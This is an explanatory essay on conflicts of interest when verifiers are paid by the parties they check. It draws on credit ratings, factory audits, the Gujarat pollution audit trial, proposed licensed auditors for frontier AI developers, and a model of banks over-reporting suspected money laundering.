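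The agencies did hesitate to downgrade. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of one in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter from the average. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients. Shopping for lenient agencies is an unlikely explanation, because borrowers had chosen their agencies before the loan began. The pattern also held after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of borrowers hiding bad news.

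### Factory labour audits

Clothing and electronics brands rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms conducted all the audits, so the difference cannot be due to suppliers choosing a more lenient firm.

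Audit teams also recorded fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before, if they had less experience or training, or if they were all men. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers. People also tend to look where they found problems last time, so a new team may notice things that a returning one would miss. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier summary of the research, recommends rotating auditors for this reason. It adds that training in how to audit was associated with more recorded violations, but higher educational qualifications were not. People who manage such auditors told the researchers that auditors learn techniques from experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day.

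Short and colleagues had no measure of conditions in each factory apart from the auditors' reports. A supplier that pays for its own audit might be better run than one whose customer insists on an audit, and a factory may have fixed some problems by the time the same auditor returns. The results fit client capture, but they don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Two certified failures

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier, the Italian inspection company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a respected private standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues recount that some of the workers were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but this does not excuse the certification,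 which was supposed to mean that workers could get out.

It is harder to say why the auditors passed the building. They may have been protecting a client or been careless, or the managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit. A sincere difference of opinion is the least likely explanation. In Germany, survivors and relatives sued KiK, the factory's main customer, rather than the certifier. The court dismissed their claim in 2019 because they had brought it too late.

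The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. European law required a "notified body", a certifier designated by a member state, to check PIP's quality system, but let PIP choose and pay the certifier. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose staff visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and did not inspect PIP's business records or the finished implants. PIP's employees hid the silicone before visits. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

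A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when a certifier must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

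The European court's rule gives a certifier an incentive not to look closely. Its wider duties begin when it has evidence of a problem, and it is unlikely to find any if it announces its visits and doesn't read the invoices. PIP did deceive TÜV Rheinland, as the certifier said, but detecting deception is a large part of a certifier's job. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory.

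### When paid verifiers do good work

Many verifiers give useful opinions about the clients who pay them. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the period when Moody's and S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings. After each agency switched, it became relatively better at predicting defaults. Higher ratings under issuer-pay may therefore partly reflect greater accuracy, contrary to what Jiang and colleagues concluded. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) finds that neither payment model is reliably better. S&P, paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

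Investors who pay for ratings have preferences about the results. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, would like its rating to stay high. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, investor-paid raters favoured their clients' positions, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could be expected to examine the rating closely.

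Buyers with their own money at risk can provide that scrutiny. John Moody sold the first bond ratings in 1909 as a printed book, which no law obliged anyone to consult. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) shows that the ratings moved bond yields, so investors evidently found them informative. Demand for ratings depended less on their accuracy once regulators wrote them into their rules. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) traces this change. Underwriters Laboratories is a similar example in product safety. It charges manufacturers for its tests but began with the support of fire insurers.

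However, informed buyers may protect only themselves. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks making rating-linked loans charged more where a downgrade would be costly, as if they expected the agency to be lenient. The banks were also more likely to sell those loans, and sold them sooner. The mutual funds and other investors who bought them received much less extra interest for the same risk. The original lenders had recognized that ratings were inflated, but this didn't make the agencies stricter. Patients choosing an implant had even less chance of recognizing that a certificate was unreliable.

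Severe professional sanctions may also make a verifier more careful. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues tested had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Even those who imagined working for the company refused to approve its accounts about 70 percent of the time. The researchers thought the firm's fate had made the auditors suspicious, although the accounts they had chosen for the test were also at the edge of what the rules allow. The rating agencies S&P and Moody's faced milder sanctions. They reached large settlements with the American government over their ratings before the crisis, and promised to keep business concerns out of their judgements. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements reduced favouritism, which stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016 in the loans they studied.

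A verifier with many small clients loses less income when one leaves. Agencies that rated complex mortgage products depended on a few large clients. Bolton and colleagues cite an official review in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals, so an agency that offended one of them could lose a large part of its business. But having many clients does not by itself prevent leniency. The firm that Short and colleagues studied audited thousands of factories, and its auditors still recorded fewer violations when the factory was paying.

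## Changing who picks and pays the auditor, from Gujarat to AI

In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let four economists change how some factories got their auditors. For two years one group of factories neither chose nor paid the firm that measured their pollution, while a comparison group carried on as before. The trial is probably the best evidence on whether a regulator can stop auditors from being lenient with the clients they depend on. It is also a standard for judging American plans to have private auditors check the most powerful AI models. Most of those plans let the company being audited choose its auditor.

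### Gujarat's audit market

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed unable to keep pollution within legal limits. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, took readings of air and waste water, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

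The audits were still unreliable, as regulators, auditors and factory managers all admitted to Duflo and colleagues before the trial began. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000. The board assumed the reports were inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to end the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but the court kept the requirement.

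### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them into a reformed scheme at random and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the auditor found.
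3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

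The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they were checking. Auditors knew about the backchecks from the start, although in the first year nobody specified a penalty for doing badly on them. Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants in the comparison group without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

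### What the auditors reported

Readings of soot and dust from boiler chimneys show most clearly how auditors misreported pollution under the old rules. Auditors reported 93 percent of the comparison plants as within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73 percent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a standard pass cost less than measuring and documenting a very good result.

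Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings in the comparison group falsely showed compliance. Auditors working under the reformed scheme were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and their understatement of pollution levels shrank by nearly 70 percent. But they were still not entirely truthful. They placed 39 percent of soot readings in the band just under the limit, where the backchecks found only 14 percent.

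Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked in both groups at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a plant in the other group. The reform therefore can't have worked just by attracting better auditors. The difference also can't be explained by the firms having more money or knowing that researchers were studying them, since either would have improved their work in both groups. A stricter comparison, which set each firm's readings against the matching backchecks, found a difference in the same direction but with less certainty, partly because far fewer readings had a backcheck.

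The result bears on the argument that bad audits come mostly from honest people with an unconscious bias. Whether or not these auditors misreported knowingly, their accuracy changed from one plant to the next with the terms of the job. But a chimney reading leaves little room for sincere error, so the trial can't show how well the same reform would work on an auditor who has to form an opinion.

### Why nobody can separate the four parts

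Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the reforms would have worked alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Backchecks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random to a plant that pays too little may not be able to afford the measurements.

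The reform changed two terms in the willingness test at the same time. Random assignment brings λ, the chance that a strict auditor loses the client, close to zero, and backchecks raise q, the chance that somebody discovers a lax auditor.

There is some weaker evidence about two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, as the plants became cleaner, then jumped as soon as accuracy pay began. The comparison group had no such jump, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful. Auditors also became more accurate at comparison plants after the colleges had backchecked one of their clients there, presumably because they realised their work might be checked. Neither the bonus nor the auditors' discovery of the backchecks was randomly assigned, so other changes could have contributed.

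### From truthful audits to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.13 standard deviations is about 27 milligrams a litre, nearly as much as the legal limit of 30.) Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants also made the average difference larger. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

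The reform hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limit, which was 57 percent in the comparison group and less than three points higher in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, while plants slightly over the limit mostly had not.

The board's enforcement record explains this well. The researchers matched thousands of its inspections with the action that followed. Plants emitting up to one and a half times the limit received a closure warning or had their power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at over ten times the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the trial, so the threat was credible. An accurate audit was therefore likely to lead to a warning or disconnection for a plant far over the limit, but not for one just over it. If the board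 had punished nobody, the auditors might have become just as truthful without the air and water getting any cleaner.

The reform did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Each year, around 30 percent of the plants filed no report, with no significant difference between the groups. Some claimed the rule did not apply to them, and others risked a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly through lower pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive. Still, the sums are small, and measuring a fifth of the readings twice is a reasonable expense for checking whether the rest are accurate.

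### Statewide adoption

Since March 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither an auditor nor an official can influence who goes where. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports that plants now pay a fixed amount for the audit, whereas in the trial they paid nothing. The new system keeps the more important feature of the trial, which is that a plant has no obvious way to reward leniency, short of a bribe, because it chooses neither the auditor nor the fee.

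J-PAL's account describes the assignment and the fixed cost, but not whether the board still carries out backchecks or pays for accuracy. It also gives no later measurement of how truthful the audits are. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. The evidence of success therefore covers only two years, and the statewide scheme may be doing better or worse.

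For some pollutants, Gujarat now relies less on visiting auditors. Factories in Surat have installed devices that send the regulator live readings of particle emissions from their chimneys, and the state has set up an emissions market that uses those readings. J-PAL reports that plants in this market cut emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with plants under the ordinary rules. A continuous meter is the extreme case of raising q, though someone still has to check it for tampering.

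### Licensed private auditors for AI

Several American proposals would give private auditors a central role in regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The government would choose a level of safety and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether developers reach it. IVOs would compete for the developers' business.

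The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who has written on the idea with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls this a regulatory market. Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, and the government would hold those regulators responsible for the results. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues for a version he calls private governance and compares it to bank supervision. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, summarises the reasoning for such proposals before arguing against it. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and a sensible rule may be useless after a year of technical change. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep their methods current.

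The nonprofit Fathom, which takes no donations from AI companies, turned Ball's version into model legislation. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said he expects attempts to write perfect rules and freeze them in place to fail. He argues that a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes would work.

The argument about outdated rules is persuasive, but the argument about competition depends on what the verifiers compete to provide. Before the trial, Gujarat's certified private auditors already competed by offering cheap reports that showed compliance, which was what their customers wanted. Under the reform, they competed on accuracy, because the more accurate half received a bonus. A regulator could make AI verifiers compete on accuracy too, without letting developers choose them.

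### What the American bills provide

The most detailed of these plans is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. By early December, Trahan had put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision leaves stronger state laws in force. The July version would have overridden state safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized at the time in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Neither version is law, and the details below are from the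 July text.

That text requires two kinds of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO has a harder task, because it judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

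The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time. The developer must then publish a version with sensitive material removed. This improves on credit ratings, because a developer cannot bury a report it dislikes. But the developer can still choose which licensed IVO to hire, and nothing in the July text stops it from replacing a strict one. The rules for the yearly compliance audit ban payment by results, but those for IVOs do not, although the department would have to write its own rules on conflicts of interest.

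California and Connecticut have tried to make certification attractive instead of compulsory. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, failed in the 2026 session. It would have protected a developer from some lawsuits if the developer met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea. According to Weil, the developer would typically select and pay the IVO under these arrangements.

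| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant, at a price it negotiates | New certificate every two years | Less risk of a penalty |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a flat rate | Backchecks of 20% of readings | Less risk of a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Federal licence, and repeat assessments if an official orders them | No finding against the developer |
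| California SB 813 (failed in 2026) | The developer | The developer | Accreditation by the attorney general | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted in 2026) | The developer | The developer | State approval of up to five IVOs | Help in court, short of full protection |

All three American schemes pick and pay auditors in ways much closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the trial. The last column also matters to the auditor's motives, because the more a certificate is worth to a developer, the more the developer will pay for an easy one, just as issuers paid most for inflated ratings when investors were easiest to sell to. A shield from lawsuits could be worth a great deal. Weil adds that a shield would change the developer's aim from reducing the risk of harm it may have to pay for, by whatever method is cheapest, to doing only what earns the shield.

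Some bills would leave only part of the job to private firms. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would use IVOs but also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models directly. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three federal proposals but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

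Some developers will have outside auditors sooner than that. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They hire the auditors themselves and face no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). An audit on those terms may still find useful things, particularly if the company wants to know about them, but it puts little pressure on a company that doesn't.

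### Weil's objection and the reply about licences

Weil objects that letting developers choose their IVO invites client capture, because they can shop around for a lenient one. He doesn't think the success of Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company that manufacturers pay, is a good answer. People who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust, and the manufacturer has a reason to pay for serious tests. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Weil would have insurers take over the verifier's role.

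Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too leniently. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires revocation if, for example, an IVO departs seriously from the assessment plan it submitted, loses its independence from the AI industry, or uses methods that technical change has made obsolete. It also requires revocation if a model that the IVO verified turns out not to have been safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it.

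Weil answers that the government is supposed to need private verifiers because it lacks expertise, but to catch a lenient verifier it would have to second-guess technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government that could reliably do both would need verifiers much less.

The Gujarat evidence mostly supports Weil on the danger. The board could take away an auditor's certificate under the old rules, yet 29 percent of readings were false passes. A penalty has little effect if nobody looks for the offence. But the trial suggests that Weil gives up on licensing too early. The regulator needed access to a second group of competent people, with no stake in the result, to repeat one reading in five. It did not have to become an expert in every plant or redo every audit.

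The threat of revocation would be more effective if developers could not choose or replace their IVO. By the willingness test, an auditor that cannot lose its client has reason to be strict even if the regulator is unlikely to catch it being lax, so a modest ability to detect laxity might be enough to keep IVOs honest.

The regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only two or three licensed IVOs have the staff to assess a frontier developer, revoking one licence could leave some developers with nobody to assess them. The July text requires the GAO to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so its drafters evidently saw the risk. The text also gives IVOs immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which a victim would have to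 prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may persuade cautious firms to become IVOs, but it also means that a lenient IVO has little to lose except its licence and reputation.

### How much of an AI audit can somebody repeat?

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with a fixed limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That judgement is much vaguer than a chimney reading, and nobody can check it by measurement. Experience will rarely correct it either, because a reckless developer may go for years without a catastrophe.

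Paying IVOs for matching each other on such a question would reward conformity, because two lax assessors could easily agree where two honest ones could disagree. It might also punish the one firm that had noticed something new.

But a second team could repeat many parts of an assessment. It could rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, try again to get round the model's safeguards, or check whether the developer had used the security controls described in its published framework. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the IVO tested and give the second team the same access. Results would vary with the testers' skill, so a mismatch would not always mean that the first team had been careless. A large, one-sided pattern of mismatches would still be informative, and a pattern of that kind exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

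The July text lets the Commerce Department official order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but does not require it. These orders need not be random or regular, and the same organization may do the work again. Rechecks will probably be less frequent if an official has to decide, case by case, to challenge a powerful company's audit than if audits are chosen by lottery. Rechecking a fixed share of audits without warning, using people who do not compete for the developers' business, would be closer to what succeeded in Gujarat.

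Random assignment and a fixed fee are easier to copy, because neither requires anyone to know the correct audit result. If AI safety is hard to remeasure, the regulator will have more trouble catching lenient auditors afterwards, which is a reason not to let developers choose their own. But an IVO with a guaranteed client and fee might do as little work as possible. Assignments should also last longer than a few months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it surely would with a frontier developer.

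All of this would cost less than it sounds because there are so few companies. Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 plants, which is a good reason to use private auditors. With five very large developers and two IVO reports a year from each, a 20 percent sample would be two reports, and a government could afford to recheck all ten. It could also do the original assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan that assumed private assessors, argues that government assessment might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs. The same comments warn that any such system is limited by the staff and tools of CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing. Weil has a similar worry about expertise, but hiring enough people to examine five companies is much easier than hiring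 enough to examine a whole industry.

Honest assessments also need to have consequences. In Gujarat the worst polluters cleaned up because the board was known to cut off their electricity. Under the July text, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend work on the model. The consequences are weaker for less urgent problems. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses the IVO access or fails to respond to a report. The section on IVOs sets no fine for responding and then leaving the problem unfixed, although the department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. A developer with a less urgent problem would be in a similar position to a Gujarat plant slightly over the limit, which had little reason to care whether its auditor told the truth.

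The revocation rule might create a different problem by encouraging IVOs to report too much. An IVO keeps its licence after a failure if it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, so its safest course is to report every weakness, however slight. The department would then have to pick out the serious warnings with the same limited staff.

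## Banks as police: why fines produce reports

Banks have worked for decades under the kind of incentive that the FRONTIER Act's revocation rule might create for AI assessors. A bank can be fined many millions of dollars for missing a criminal's transfer, while reporting an innocent customer costs it little more than the paperwork. Banks therefore have good reason to report a great deal. Economists disagree about whether the police learn more or less as a result.

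### What the law requires of banks

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful. American controls on it began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records of their customers' accounts and report every cash transaction above $10,000. *Anti-Money Laundering*, by Judge and Kashyap, traces how Congress extended these duties. Congress made laundering a separate crime in 1986, and after the attacks of September 2001 it required banks to look into their customers more closely and watch for terrorist funds. It has never raised the $10,000 threshold, so inflation has brought far more transactions above it.

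A fixed threshold is simple to apply, but people can avoid it by splitting their deposits. Somebody with $50,000 in cash can make six deposits, each below the $10,000 limit. In 1996 the United States therefore added the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file on activity it considers suspicious, such as a run of deposits just under the limit. According to *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), officials deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around a definition and banks had to keep learning how laundering is done.

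To recognise a suspicious transfer, a bank has to know who its customer is, including the people behind a company, and what is normal for that customer. It monitors accounts for anything that doesn't fit and reports it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which passes the reports to investigators. In Kraakman's terms, a bank can follow the cash rule as a bouncer, but it has to act as a chaperone to meet its duty to report suspicion. Proposals for cloud computing companies to check their customers borrow from this system.

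A bank is not allowed to tell the customer about a report. Five federal agencies restated that rule in September 2026, although Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that banks may still discuss the underlying transactions and ask where the money came from. Secrecy protects the investigation, and it also makes the bank more willing to report, because the bank can report a client and keep the account, whereas an auditor who refuses a certificate may lose the client. In the willingness test, λ is close to zero for filing a report and 1 for closing the account.

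### TD Bank and the cost of looking

Without the threat of a penalty, a bank has little reason to look for money laundering and report it. The bank pays for the staff and software, and it earns as much from a launderer's deposits as from anyone else's.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not update its controls between January 2014 and October 2023 to deal with risks it knew about. Senior executives prioritised customer convenience and a "flat cost paradigm", under which spending was not supposed to grow. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* recounts that the bank's programme looked adequate on paper, but the bank failed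 to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over about ten years. Criminal networks laundered more than $670 million through the bank, according to the Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties*.

Employees could see some of this happening. Fortune (2024) reported that one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," about a large scheme that the authorities linked to the fentanyl trade. The penalties came to $3.1 billion, and regulators capped the bank's assets.

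The Justice Department's account suggests that TD was mainly saving on the cost of checking (m) and avoiding inconvenience to its ordinary customers. It probably made little profit from the launderers themselves, relative to its size. The $3.1 billion penalty was more than four times the amount laundered, but the prospect of it might not have deterred the bank. If TD had thought its chance of being caught was 5 percent, as in the earlier auditor example, the expected cost would have been $155 million, or about $16 million a year. A large bank could plausibly save more than that by not keeping its monitoring systems up to date.

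### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Governments use fines to change that calculation. Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built the first formal model of how banks respond. He named it after the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose repeated false alarms led people to ignore a real one.

The model follows a single transfer, which is money laundering with probability α. If the bank pays to monitor the transfer, it receives a signal, either high (suspicious) or low, which is right with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

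The result depends on what the government cannot learn. A banker who is nearly certain and one who is faintly uneasy file the same form, so a report doesn't show how strong the suspicion was. Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it decided whether to report. The government also fines banks only for missed cases, not for false alarms.

After a high signal, the probability that the transfer is laundering is

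β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

and after a low signal it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

In each formula, the denominator is the overall chance of that signal, and the numerator is the chance of getting it from a criminal transfer.

Suppose a report costs the bank c, the fine is F, and the government investigates a fraction i of the transfers that nobody reported. A bank that stays silent about a transfer expects to lose βiF, where β is the probability that the transfer is criminal. It files a report if that is more than c. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank will therefore report high signals and ignore low ones when

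c / (iβ₁) < F < c / (iβ₀)

Below this range it reports nothing, and above it everything.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of a bank's million transfers are criminal, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time.

| | High signal | Low signal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal transfers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful transfers | 99,000 | 891,000 |
| All transfers | 108,000 | 892,000 |
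| Chance that a transfer is criminal | 8.3% | 0.11% |

Even with a signal this accurate, more than nine in ten suspicious-looking transfers are lawful, because lawful transfers are so much more common. Still, an investigator who picks a reported transfer is about eight times as likely to find laundering as one who picks a transfer at random.

Suppose each report costs the bank $20 and the government investigates 5 percent of unreported transfers. The bank will report a high signal if the fine is more than about $4,800, and will also report a low signal if the fine is more than about $357,000. If the fine is between those amounts, the bank files 108,000 reports. If the fine is higher, it files a million, of which 1 percent concern criminals, and the government knows no more than it would with no reports. If investigators could look into 10,000 reports, they could expect to find about 833 cases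 of laundering if the bank had filed 108,000 reports, and 100 if it had filed a million.

The range is wide, so it might seem easy for a government to stay inside it. But it moves with assumptions that nobody knows precisely. Monitoring costs raise the lower limit, to about $7,000 if the bank spends $1 on each transfer. More investigation lowers both limits. If the government investigated 10 percent of unreported transfers, the upper limit would drop to about $178,000, and a bank facing a $250,000 fine would switch from selective reporting to reporting everything. (Takáts has the government choose its own rate of investigation. With these probabilities it would choose one well below 5 percent, which would raise both limits.)

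As the fine rises in the model, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than it would be with no fines, because it pays for the monitoring and the reports and gets no information from them. Prosecutions fall all the way back partly because the model assumes only two signals. Real suspicions vary in strength, so a rising fine would probably lead a bank to report weaker and weaker ones.

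### Lower fines or a fee per report

The simplest remedy Takáts proposes is a smaller fine. He argues that severe penalties, which economists often recommend for crimes that are hard to detect, don't suit banks. The banks in his model are honest informants, so a severe penalty has no crime to deter and only makes them less selective about what they report. Regulators could also give banks with a good reporting record a period without fines.

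One seemingly perverse consequence is that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A government more worried about terrorism will investigate more transfers, including ones that nobody reported, which already makes it riskier for banks not to report. If the government also raises the fine, banks may report everything. Takáts thinks the US may have made this mistake with the Patriot Act of 2001, which increased penalties after the September 11 attacks.

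His other main proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every additional report makes the others a little less informative, and a fee would make the bank pay for some of that loss. The government could return the money to the banking industry, so banks as a group would lose nothing.

A fee would matter most if filing became very cheap. Suppose software cut the cost of a report in the example from $20 to 10 cents, while monitoring cost $1 a transfer. The bank would monitor only if the fine exceeded about $2,200, but a bank that monitored would report everything at any fine above about $1,800. No level of fine would then produce selective reporting, whereas a fee of $20 a report would restore nearly the original range of fines that produce it. Filing was not especially cheap when Takáts wrote, since FinCEN estimated that a report took between half an hour and three hours of a compliance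 officer's time.

Charging banks for the reports they file to help the police would be hard to defend in public, and TD Bank's guilty plea shows a weakness in the idea of banks as honest informants. TD failed to monitor some transactions, so it was not sending FinCEN too many weak reports about them. Lowering fines and charging for reports would both give a bank like that more reason not to monitor transactions.

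### The American evidence

Takáts compared his predictions with American figures from the mid-1990s to 2004. By one measure, fines and compensation payments for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN began fining firms for failing to report in 2002, and its fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions increased by about 20,000 a year on average between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering declined after 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

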